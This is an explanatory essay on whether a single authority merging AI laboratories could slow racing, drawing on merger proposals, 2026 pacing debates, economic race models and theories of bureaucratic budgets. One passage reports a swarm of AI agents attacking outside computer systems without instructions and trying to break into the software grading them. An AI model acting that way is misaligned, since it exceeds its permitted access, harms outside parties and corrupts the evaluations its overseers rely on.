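# Can one authority restrain rivalry among its own AI development teams?

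## What would it mean for one authority to pace several AI teams?

A merged AI program is an organisation that has absorbed several competing AI laboratories. The United States has no such program, but writers and officials have proposed one since 2024, nearly always with the federal government in charge. They want protection against spies and a lawful chain of command over a very powerful technology. Some also want to end the commercial rivalry that tempts companies to cut corners. That last hope rests on the assumption that laboratories under one authority will move at the speed it picks.

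### Why AI laboratories hurry

Frontier companies, those with the most capable AI systems in existence or in training, compete for customers, researchers and money. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of firms in an outright race for market share and investors' cash. Each month a firm spends testing a model gives its rivals time to release a better one. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a personal blog post, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned in the prospectus for its November 2026 stock market listing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue.

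The company gains from haste, while much of the harm from a badly tested system would fall on people outside it. So all the laboratories may go faster than any of them thinks wise. Each might accept a slower race, but none wants to slow down alone.

AI developers may compete for more than money. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the firm Gladstone AI, quote a former OpenAI researcher on why the company's leaders neglected security. He stressed that he was guessing, but his explanation was that falling behind would cost them their power and their "chance at glory". If he was right, government ownership would not remove the motive, because a government program can also offer power and glory.

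### Principals, agents and the budget

Economists have a pair of terms for this kind of relationship. A principal is the person or body that funds and directs others' work. An agent works for the principal but has aims and information of its own. (An AI system that acts is something else, an "AI agent".)

Suppose a homeowner hires one builder to convert her attic and another to convert her cellar, and tells them that whoever finishes first will get the contract for an extension. She is the principal and the builders are her agents. She also holds the budget authority, the power to decide how much money each of them gets, for what, and when. She wants them to go slowly enough for an inspector to check the wiring before it is plastered over. But the builders want the extension contract, and only they know which cables they ran badly. She can stop the work by withholding payment. Getting them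 to work at a careful speed is harder, because she sees only the finished walls and her own promise makes them hurry.

In a merged program, the authority in charge is the principal, like the homeowner, and its agents are research teams, government agencies, contractors and individual officials. Pacing means setting a slower rate of capability development than the teams would choose, and holding them to it. Internal racing occurs when teams under one principal rush because they are rewarded for finishing before the others. A principal can announce a pace and still fail to get it if internal racing continues.

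Control of funding should matter more in AI than in most fields, because training a frontier system requires a huge amount of compute (chips, data centres and electricity). But a government might not control all of the funding. Harris and Harris put the 2025 infrastructure spending of the largest cloud companies at $300 billion, most of it for AI, and note that this was already almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. They doubt that Washington could pay for the whole program. They propose letting private investors share in the returns from models that the program can safely sell, while the government pays for security, control and oversight. Under that arrangement, the people who finance capability work would still gain from faster progress, and the authority would control only part of the funding.

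### What the proposals say about speed

Most plans for a merged program are meant to make AI development faster, at least faster than China's. The best known is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 manifesto, *Situational Awareness*. He presents it mainly as a forecast. He expects that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human experts across most fields, and that the leading laboratories will merge into it "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). He does not think this requires outright nationalisation. Cloud companies, laboratories and the government might form a joint venture, with ties to the Defense Department like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The former rivals could then survive inside the program as contractors.

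Aschenbrenner does argue for restraint. He foresees an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and he fears that competition could push every company to race through it. The United States might want to use some of its lead over China to solve safety problems, but separate laboratories would have to coordinate to do so. He pictures leaders deciding whether to hold back a training run for three months because the safety measurements are ambiguous, just as intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the current model. He thinks such decisions need a chain of command because ordinary regulation could not keep up with them. Yet in Situational Awareness the head of the government project also has orders "to build AGI, and to build it fast", and the project's purpose is to beat authoritarian states. Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident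 that a government project would handle this trade-off competently, but he thinks startups would handle it worse.

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the rivalry between the two countries, included a similar idea in an official document. Harris and Harris describe it as a formal recommendation for a "Manhattan Project for AGI". The original was a crash program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, so the name suggests urgency rather than patience.

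Harris and Harris spent twelve months working out how such a project could run, and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They name a substantial lead over China as the top priority and write of an "imperative for speed". They argue that the lead would also help safety, because a country that is well ahead has more time to develop the tools for controlling superintelligence, their term for AI far more capable than humans at every task. But they warn that if the project came very close to superintelligence before those tools existed, continuing could do more harm than good. They therefore want the project to be able to halt development after a serious security breach, on evidence that control will be too difficult, or when its oversight is close to failing. Several leaders, each responsible for a different concern, would have to approve the riskiest training runs.

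They think the Department of Energy is the most likely owner. Most of the specialists they consulted, including people inside government, doubted that officials could run such a project day to day, so the report limits the government to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control and the chain of command. The companies would continue to do the technical work. This is a pure principal–agent arrangement, because the government would be in charge but the companies would know how the work was going.

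A more cautious text reached the House of Representatives in June 2026. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), a proposed addition to the annual defence bill, would have the Department of Defense "assess the value" of a centralised, highly secure project of its own to develop AGI. The amendment would not create the project. The assessment would cover the project's chain of command, size, location, staffing, security, emergency plans and geopolitical considerations. The listed topics do not include the speed of development. The Rules Committee decides which amendments the House debates, and the text takes effect only if it remains in the bill that becomes law.

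*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) gives restraint more weight. It considers a scenario in which a government directly controls development, and sets out four priorities and seven safety features to reduce the risks. On this approach, the project's safety has to come from its design.

### How pacing became a live issue in 2026

Until September 2026, the idea of deliberately slowing AI had little support among the people who build it. That month, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading competitors, called for a slower rate of improvement across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside computer systems,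 including Hugging Face's, without instructions to do so, and had tried to break into the software that was grading them. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if the companies used it well. His essay also directs readers to an employees' open letter on pacing.

Amodei proposed three steps rather than a merger: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, then common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He conceded that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need the government's support. A merged program has an advantage here, because a single organisation can slow down without an agreement with its competitors.

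The other executives responded favorably, though they did not all mean the same thing. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that did only this would delay its releases without slowing frontier development.

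President Trump refused to slow down. The government instead offered the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, a one-page voluntary agreement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and notes that nobody can enforce it in court. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the rest, but none of these promises concerns speed. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single method of testing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

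On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, but asks for legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a public agency could extend the wait. The authorities could also block the training or use of a model that did not meet the safety standard for its capability level.

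This would be a common rule that limits the speed of development at every laboratory and leaves the companies separate. Anyone who favours a merger to pace development therefore has to show that common ownership would do something such a rule could not.

Anthropic's own first steps were smaller. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and began a trial in which it waits 14 days, compared with the 60 or more that the proposed law would require. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days so short that it is almost worthless. Tech Trenches complains that only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start training and when it does start, so outsiders cannot tell how long it waited. This second complaint is more directly relevant to any future principal.

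### Ending a race, slowing down and slowing a rival

People who talk about "ending the race" often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the teams stop competing, whether the frontier advances more slowly, and whether a foreign rival slows down too.

The fact that several AI teams have merged is poor evidence of how fast the frontier will move. If two laboratories merge and their staff give up their rivalry, they can share chips, data and unpublished methods, and avoid duplicating experiments. Unless the authority orders otherwise, the frontier may well move faster than before. Aschenbrenner counts on something like this when he writes of bringing together the best scientists and using every available chip. Conversely, two teams may compete bitterly for years, but the frontier will still move slowly if the authority gives neither of them enough compute for a larger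 training run.

An American authority would not decide how fast China develops AI. Harris and Harris expect that a national project would use too much electricity to hide, and that China would respond by accelerating its own work and trying to disrupt the American effort. Amodei hopes to slow down while keeping the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants restrictions on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and better protection against model theft. The first reactions from China were hostile. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called the September plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

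Whether China would pause also affects how people judge slowing down at home. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads part of Amodei's argument against a pause as an argument against pausing without China, and wants him to say whether he would accept a pause that included everyone. A merged program would face the same question from its own teams. If its leaders believed that China would not wait, they would have less reason to slow their teams, however firmly they controlled them.

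### The claim and the doubt

The argument for common control is simple and strong. Companies hurry because a company that waits alone loses, and a single authority can make every team wait at the same time. It needs no treaty between competitors and no new statute for each new danger. If it controls the compute, it can refuse a training run and so prevent a team from getting ahead of the others by training a larger model.

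A merger may change what people compete for without ending the competition. Teams would compete for the next allocation of compute, agencies for control of the program, contractors for follow-on work, and researchers for credit for getting there first. All of them would know more than the authority about their own progress and which checks they had skipped. The authority would probably have won its funding by promising to beat China, so a team that asked for more time would be asking the authority to put that promise at risk.

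## How much of the race would common control remove in theory?

Economists model technology races as a few rivals who each choose how fast to go, then change one condition, such as the number of rivals or the reward for winning, to see how the speeds respond. For a merged program, the most useful comparison is between laboratories that choose their own speeds and laboratories that all obey a common rule. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes this comparison. It covers separate companies and does not discuss merging them, but its results are the best theoretical argument for giving one authority control of the pace.

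Gan starts from the commercial pressure to hurry, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes. He adds a danger that all the laboratories share, and works out how much each factor contributes to their speed.

### The price of a month's delay

In Gan's model, each laboratory divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research (the work that produces stronger models). Safety research always gets 5%, and the laboratory chooses the share for capability research. That share determines how quickly the laboratory gets through a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI system that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. During this period there may be a catastrophe, meaning a disastrous failure or a loss of control over AI, and a catastrophe at one laboratory ruins them all.

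Slowing down reduces this danger by letting safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives, but increases it by exposing everyone for longer to the dangerous systems that already exist. Gan measures the danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes if it has not struck yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so a total of 1.39 means a 75% probability. He defines V, the "value of a month", as the amount by which total hazard falls if all the laboratories take one month longer.

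Suppose N laboratories are equally advanced and one of them considers waiting a month. Its eventual profits would arrive a month later, which would reduce their value by a fraction r. It would also be less likely to win the prize for commercial leadership. This second loss is a fraction κ(N − 1)π/N of the laboratory's expected value, where κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning and π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner.

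In return, the laboratory gets a lower risk of losing everything. Cutting total hazard by 0.01 raises its expected value by about 1%, so it can compare the benefit directly with the costs. But only one laboratory has slowed down, so hazard falls by V/N rather than V. It accepts the delay if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives what Gan calls the hurdle, the smallest hazard reduction for which a racing laboratory accepts a month's delay:

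V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule, all the laboratories wait together. Waiting reduces the hazard by the full V and puts no laboratory behind the others, so the prize no longer affects the calculation. The only remaining cost is that profits arrive later, so the hurdle is r.

The difference between r and Nr comes from the hazard externality, the part of the danger from a developer's speed that falls on others. A developer that waits also protects its rivals, but it gains nothing from that, so it waits less than would be best for the group.

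Gan sets r at 0.25% a month (3% a year) and π at 0.50. He sets κ at 0.075, so that a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against each rival by about 2.5. With three laboratories, the hurdle is 8.3% a month. Ordinary impatience contributes 0.25 points of this, the hazard externality 0.50 and the prize 7.5. The common rule's hurdle is 0.25%, which is 33 times lower. Laboratories facing a 75% chance of catastrophe would wait another month only if a month's wait by all of them cut that chance by about two percentage points.

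### What happens to speed and risk

Laboratories in the model slow down until another month of delay would remove too little hazard to clear the hurdle. Gan's main results are as follows.

| Who chooses the speed | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four racing laboratories | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
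| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Going from three laboratories to two removes 22 percentage points of risk, about a third of what the common rule removes. This is only a rough guide to a partial merger, because in Gan's exercise the third laboratory's compute disappears along with the laboratory, whereas in a real merger someone would still have that compute.

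Voluntary restraint by one company reduces the risk less than the common rule does. If only one of the three laboratories adopts the rule's research share, its rivals cut their shares only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

The common rule also works only if the authority is very patient. A research share of 0.06% is close to a halt, and 69 months is almost six years. If the authority could delay arrival by only a year, it would reduce the risk to 47%, which is below 75% but far above 6%. Anyone who cites the 6% figure in favour of a merger is assuming that the authority would nearly halt its teams' research for years.

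Gan also tries to separate the effect of the contest for the prize from that of the hazard externality, which is the harm that each laboratory's speed does to the others. If he first makes the prize independent of speed, risk falls to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If he first makes each laboratory count the harm to others, risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's share depends on the order because the two pressures multiply each other. Averaged over both orders, it is 65% of the gap.

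### How far to trust the numbers

Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says that they describe a scenario and are not estimates. He assumed that racing laboratories put half of their compute into capability research and chose the κ that would make them do so, without measuring it in any market. Impatience and the hazard externality explain only 0.75 points of an 8.3% hurdle, so the contest must account for the rest. The prize's large role therefore follows mostly from the assumed speed of the race.

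A common rule has less to fix when the danger is lower. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A racing laboratory's hurdle is then 1.7% a month, 6.9 times the common rule's, and the common rule lowers the risk from 25% to 3.8%. The contest now explains 44% of the gap on average, less than the hazard externality. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5 to 10%, which are too low for the model to work as intended. Below about 11.8%, no value of κ produces a race at the assumed speed, because impatience and the hazard externality already push the laboratories past that speed.

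A very short takeoff causes a similar problem in the model. If the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes laboratories settle on a 50% research share. When Gan keeps κ at its original value for periods of 9 and 12 months, the laboratories race at the maximum share. A shorter period concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so finishing early avoids more of it.

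The benefit of common control also depends on progress in safety research. If researchers learned nothing from extra time, delay would only prolong the danger, and in Gan's calibration neither the racing laboratories nor a common authority would slow down. But progress in safety does not remove the incentive to race. When Gan raises the share of compute for safety at every laboratory from 5% to 25%, the racing laboratories put all their remaining compute into capability research, and the risk falls only to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under a common rule with the same safety effort. For this reason he expects the White House Accord, which lets each company choose its own speed, to have no effect on the race.

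Other simplifications could push the results in either direction. Each laboratory picks one research share for the whole period and cannot react when a rival pulls ahead. Gan leaves out revenue earned along the way, benefits to customers and access by foreign developers. His common rule maximises the combined value of the laboratories and leaves out the losses that a catastrophe would inflict on everyone else. An authority that counted those losses would have reason to go slower than the rule prescribes, while one that feared a foreign rival might want to go faster.

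### Three teams inside one program

The following example, which is not in Gan's paper, applies his formula to a merged program whose three teams still choose their own speeds and train their own frontier systems.

A merger would probably shrink the prize. No team could win the whole commercial market any more, although it might still win a promotion for its leader or a larger share of next year's compute. Suppose the prize's share of the total value falls from 0.50 to 0.05. Nobody has measured this number, and it serves only to show how the formula behaves. The hurdle becomes

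3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.75% + 0.75% = 1.5% a month

A merger of this kind cuts the hurdle by more than four-fifths, from 8.3% to 1.5%. In Gan's equations, teams with that hurdle would put about 1% of their compute into capability research, take about 45 months and run a risk of about 20%, down from 75%. The smaller prize accounts for the entire drop in risk. But the hurdle is still six times the common rule's 0.25%, and the risk is more than three times as high.

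Half of the remaining hurdle comes from impatience and the hazard externality, so it would persist even if there were no prize. A common employer does not automatically remove the externality. A team leader whose career depends on her own team's results has little reason to weigh the danger her speed creates for the other two teams. She would weigh it if the principal judged her by what happened to the whole program.

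The result also depends on the other inputs. If a small head start were enough to decide which team got the next allocation, κ would be higher inside the program than in the market. Doubling κ would raise the hurdle from 1.5% to 2.25%. In Gan's lower-hazard case, cutting the prize by the same nine-tenths lowers the hurdle only from 1.7% to about 0.85%, because the prize accounts for a smaller share of the hurdle in that case.

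To get from 1.5% to 0.25%, the principal has to set one research share for all three teams and enforce it. A legislature could impose the same rule on companies that remained separate. A principal that owns every team but lets each choose its own speed has no common rule.

Ownership does make the rule easier to adopt, because an owner can order a pause without the agreement between competitors that Amodei called legally difficult. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action can deter laboratories from cooperating on safety, even when that fear has little legal basis. A joint pause is especially awkward because agreements between rivals to limit output are suspect under competition law.

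The owner would still have to enforce its order. Gan points out that a rule slowing every laboratory equally leaves their relative positions unchanged, so a laboratory that secretly goes faster still improves its chance of winning. A team in a merged program would have the same temptation as long as it gained anything from being first.

Gan finds that laboratories would also slow to the common rule's pace if each published its capability findings immediately, which he calls open source in its ideal form. No laboratory could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of its own research because every finding would advance a frontier they all shared. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. A merged program with good enough security could require its teams to share everything with each other while keeping it from outsiders.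 In Gan's model, a laboratory improves its odds of the prize by arriving before its rivals, and full sharing makes them all arrive together. But in a merged program, credit for a discovery could still go to the team that made it, so sharing would remove the contest only if the principal also stopped rewarding teams for making discoveries first.

### One frontier with three laboratories' compute

A merged program could instead devote all its chips to a single system. Gan's equations can also be used to estimate how this would affect speed, though he does not do so.

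In his model, the pace of progress rises with the square root of the compute used for capability research. Three laboratories' compute would therefore make a single frontier advance about 1.7 times as fast at any given date and level of capability. The takeoff period does not shrink by the full factor of 1.7, because installed compute doubles every six months and a program that moves faster reaches each stage with fewer chips than it would have had later. The length of the period in months is

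T = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(18γ) − 1)/√3]

where γ, the monthly growth rate of research capacity, is (ln 2)/12. The answer is about 12.5 months instead of 18. Three laboratories have become one, all competition between them has ended, and the frontier arrives five and a half months sooner because the merged program kept putting 50% of its compute into capability research.

To keep to the original 18 months, the authority would have to cut the share of its compute spent on capability research from 50% to about 16.7%. It would then do as much capability research as one of the old laboratories and have a third of its compute free for other uses. If it followed the common rule instead, it would cut the share to about 0.02% and take 69 months. Ownership is the same in all three cases, so the differences between them come entirely from the research share the authority chooses.

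If the program kept the 50% share, the risk in Gan's model would rise from 75% to about 85%. That figure is probably too pessimistic for a merger, even if his other inputs are right. He assumes that safety researchers learn no faster when total compute grows, but a program with the safety staff and chips of three laboratories should learn faster than any one of them. The 12.5-month estimate does not depend on this assumption.

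### Fewer teams, or friendlier ones

An older model gives a different reason to merge. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report later published as a journal article, models a single race among n teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and the lower its safety level, the more likely a disaster.

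The teams also have a degree of "enmity", written e. At 0, a team does not care who succeeds. At 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, the probability of disaster is

1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least as large as en. Enmity and the number of teams have exactly the same effect here. With μ and e both equal to 1, three teams produce a 67% chance of disaster. Reducing them to one team removes it, but so does keeping all three and cutting their enmity to a third. Armstrong and colleagues list merging into joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity. A merger that left its teams hating each other would gain much less.

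They find an exception to the rule that fewer teams are safer. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. They think deliberately splitting up teams would help only in very specific circumstances.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They vary the number of firms while holding the industry's total resources fixed. This is closer to a merger than Gan's exercise is, because the chips stay in the industry. With more firms, a larger share of resources goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives is higher. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects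 AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains why in an article from UChicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A firm that drops out would still suffer if another firm caused a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. A sole owner has no such reason to continue, unless it thinks a foreign program will carry on without it.

Their results on resources are more favourable to a merger than the pooled-compute calculation. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but when there are few firms it can also make the outcome safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. A well-funded merged program might therefore arrive sooner and at lower risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation improves welfare in some environments but not all. They also see promise in a public project that puts safety first alongside the private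 companies, since its caution could encourage those companies to slow down too.

### When rivals can pace themselves

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that competitors can sometimes slow down without common control, which weakens the case for it. In its model, two firms continually adjust their speed while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Neither firm is in danger as long as the more advanced one stays at or below the threshold, but the further it goes above, the greater the danger to both.

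Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous racing is. Let g be the speed at which safety advances, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own progress, and β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. If the hazard of racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing by both firms is not an equilibrium, because each would gain by pausing for a while even if its rival never slowed. Pacing is then an equilibrium, although a leader far beyond the safety threshold may still prefer to keep going. Between the two values, the firms may either race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

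A common owner would make the most difference in this middle range of danger, where both firms prefer pacing but may be stuck in a race. The owner could choose pacing for both. At lower levels of danger, the firms race because they earn more when both race than when both pace, so an owner who cared only about their combined profits would also choose to race.

Visibility makes pacing easier to sustain in this model. When firms can hide a new system until they release it, each can build a lead before its rival reacts, and pacing fails in part of the range where it would otherwise be possible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies could shorten the delay. Armstrong and colleagues conclude the opposite, that danger tends to rise as teams know more about each other's capabilities. The conclusions differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only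 once and cannot punish a rival for speeding, so knowing that the race is close only encourages them to cut corners. The model with repeated choices seems more realistic for a merged program, where teams work together for years. But a team that learns it is slightly behind just before the principal picks a winner is in the situation Armstrong and colleagues describe.

In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms push a technology forward until they decide to stop for good, and only further development is dangerous. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition never carries the technology beyond a certain ceiling, which limits how much difference a single owner could make. In one example, where better technology lowers production costs, the ceiling is only about 15% above the point at which a monopolist would stop. Gan's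 gap between 18 and 69 months is far larger, but his laboratories cannot respond to one another along the way. If detecting that a rival has stopped is slow and difficult, the firms in *Racing to Ruin* may never stop, which makes disaster certain. If they also have little trust in each other's rationality, this becomes the only outcome.

In every equilibrium with perfect visibility, the technology advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it. This minimum rises when the technology is worth more to its owner and falls when development is more dangerous. A merger can therefore remove the pressure from competitors, but the owner will still develop the technology as far as it finds worthwhile.

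## Do agencies and contractors that want larger budgets also want speed?

The authority in Gan's model picks a research share and every laboratory keeps to it. A real authority would buy its research from agencies and contractors who know better than it does how much money and time the work needs. Economists have studied such purchases since the 1960s, mostly using the theory that agency heads are budget-maximizing, meaning they seek the largest budget they can get. This theory explains how much an agency does in a year. It doesn't imply that a merged program run by such people would rush, because a large program can also be slow.

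### How an agency gets twice the program its sponsor wants

Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, set out the basic model. He assumed that an official's salary, power, reputation and freedom to make changes all rise with the total budget of her bureau, his word for a government agency. An official need not be greedy to want a larger budget. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, point out that a school superintendent who asks voters for as much money as possible may sincerely believe in the value of schools.

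Niskanen also assumed that the sponsor, usually a legislature, pays one sum for the bureau's whole output instead of a price per unit. This lets the bureau make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which succeeds because only the bureau knows its costs.

Suppose an agency supplies Q units of some service. Together they are worth 100Q − Q² to the sponsor, so each extra unit is worth a little less than the one before. Each unit costs the agency 60. The sponsor's net benefit is

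(100Q − Q²) − 60Q = 40Q − Q²

which is largest when Q is 20. Those 20 units are worth 1,600 and cost 1,200, so the sponsor would gain 400.

The head of the agency wants more than 1,200. She offers 40 units for 2,400 and claims that no smaller program would work. Forty units are worth exactly 2,400 to the sponsor, so if she asks for a dollar less, the sponsor gains by accepting. She cannot expand the program further, because 41 units would cost her 2,460 and the sponsor would pay no more than 2,419. An auditor would find no waste, since every dollar goes into production, but the last 20 units cost 1,200 and are worth only 800 to the sponsor.

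If a unit cost 40 instead of 60, she would stop at 50 units, where the total value to the sponsor peaks at 2,500. Production would cost 2,000, and the agency would have 500 to spare.

Niskanen expected bureaus to try to raise the value sponsors place on their work, for example by describing it as a military requirement. In the example, if an agency raised that value to 120Q − Q², the sponsor's ideal program would grow from 20 units to 30, the agency's own program would grow from 40 to 60, and its budget would rise by half. An AI agency that persuaded its sponsor that a foreign rival was close behind could expect a similar reward.

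The agency's bargaining power depends on what the sponsor gets if it rejects the agency's offer. Suppose the sponsor would then keep last year's program of 10 units for 600, which gives it a net benefit of 300. The sponsor will reject any offer that leaves it with less than that, so the agency can get at most 30 units. An authority that can keep using last year's AI models has a similar fallback, unless it believes that doing so means losing to China.

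### A larger budget or an easier one

In *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the economist David Friedman compares two officials. Abe has $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms. Bernie has $1 million and no duties. Friedman thinks it is better to be Bernie, and concludes that officials should want the surplus, the part of the budget left after paying the lowest possible cost of the promised work.

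Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger had made a similar correction in 1974, and Niskanen (1975), in *Bureaucrats and Politicians*, accepted it. He called the surplus the "discretionary budget". In his revised model an official's rewards depend on both output and surplus. If q is the weight of output and s the weight of surplus, the agency in the example produces

Q = 40 × (q + s)/(q + 2s)

If an official gains nothing from surplus, s is zero and she produces 40 units, as in the original model. If she gains only from surplus, q is zero and she produces 20 units, the amount the sponsor wants, but charges 1,600 for work that costs 1,200. The extra 400 pays for spare staff, comfortable offices or an easy schedule. If s and q are equal, she produces about 27 units and keeps a surplus of about 356.

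The revision weakens the link between ambition and output, and its effect on speed depends on how officials use the surplus. Shorter hours would slow the work, while extra chips for a favourite research project might speed it up. Most of the loss may also come from waste rather than overproduction. Niskanen reports an argument by Albert Breton and Ronald Wintrobe that sponsors can control excess output more easily than waste.

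### What a sponsor with authority can do

In his 1971 book on bureaucracy, Niskanen began with a passive sponsor and later let its members pursue their own interests, as The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) notes. Miller and Moe objected in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (1983) that he still had not modelled the bargain between the bureau and its sponsor. A legislature outranks its agencies, so it can make a bureau state its costs before the legislature reveals how much it wants, and it can insist on paying a flat price per unit.

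In the example, a flat price per unit is enough to restore the sponsor's ideal program, because the agency can no longer sell 40 units as a package. If the agency quotes the true cost of 60 per unit, the sponsor buys 20 units for 1,200 and keeps its gain of 400. A higher quote would shrink the agency's budget, because the sponsor would buy so many fewer units. Miller and Moe cite a real case in which Congress compared aircraft for supporting ground troops. Each Harrier cost $4.6 million, and the congressional committee seemed able to order as many or as few as it liked.

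Secrecy about the sponsor's demand matters more when costs are lower. If each unit costs 40, the sponsor would ideally buy 30 units. An agency that knew the sponsor's demand would quote 50 per unit and sell 25 units to bring in the most money, which would make the program too small.

A private contractor wants profit, not revenue. If it has no competitor and knows the sponsor's demand, it sells even less at an even higher price. The table compares the outcomes when each unit costs 60.

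| Bargain | Units | Sponsor pays | Lowest cost | Sponsor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor knows the cost and chooses | 20 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 400 |
| Package offer, official wants budget | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Package offer, official wants surplus | 20 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Package offer, official values both equally | 27 | 1,956 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Price per unit, official wants budget | 20 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 400 |
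| Price per unit, contractor knows demand | 10 | 800 | 600 | 100 |

Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, similarly argues that a bureau overproduces only if it can charge the sponsor the full value of every unit, a degree of power he considers implausible. Without that power, a bureau may produce no more than a competitive industry would, or even less.

The authority over a merged AI program would have some of this bargaining strength. Computing time already has a market price, so the authority could pay for it by the hour. A safety test would be harder to price, because the team would know better than the authority how thorough the test had been. The authority would also struggle to hide its demand after telling the public that the country must beat China.

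Much would depend on who did the overseeing. Miller and Moe consider a legislature of three equal groups that share the cost equally, where the keenest group runs the oversight committee. If that group is keen enough and the middle group's views are typical of the whole, the committee can propose a program that the middle group only just accepts. Output then goes back to 40 units, even with a flat price. But if the middle group cares much less than the average, it can block a program that would benefit the legislature as a whole. In the example, if the middle group accounted for a quarter of the legislature's initial demand instead of a third, it would accept no more than 15 units.

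### Officials who prefer interesting work

Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, doubts that senior officials care so much about size. In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) he argues that they engage in "bureau-shaping", reorganising their agencies to give themselves more of the work they like. They prefer to advise on policy in a small, expert office close to the centre of power, and happily leave routine management to others.

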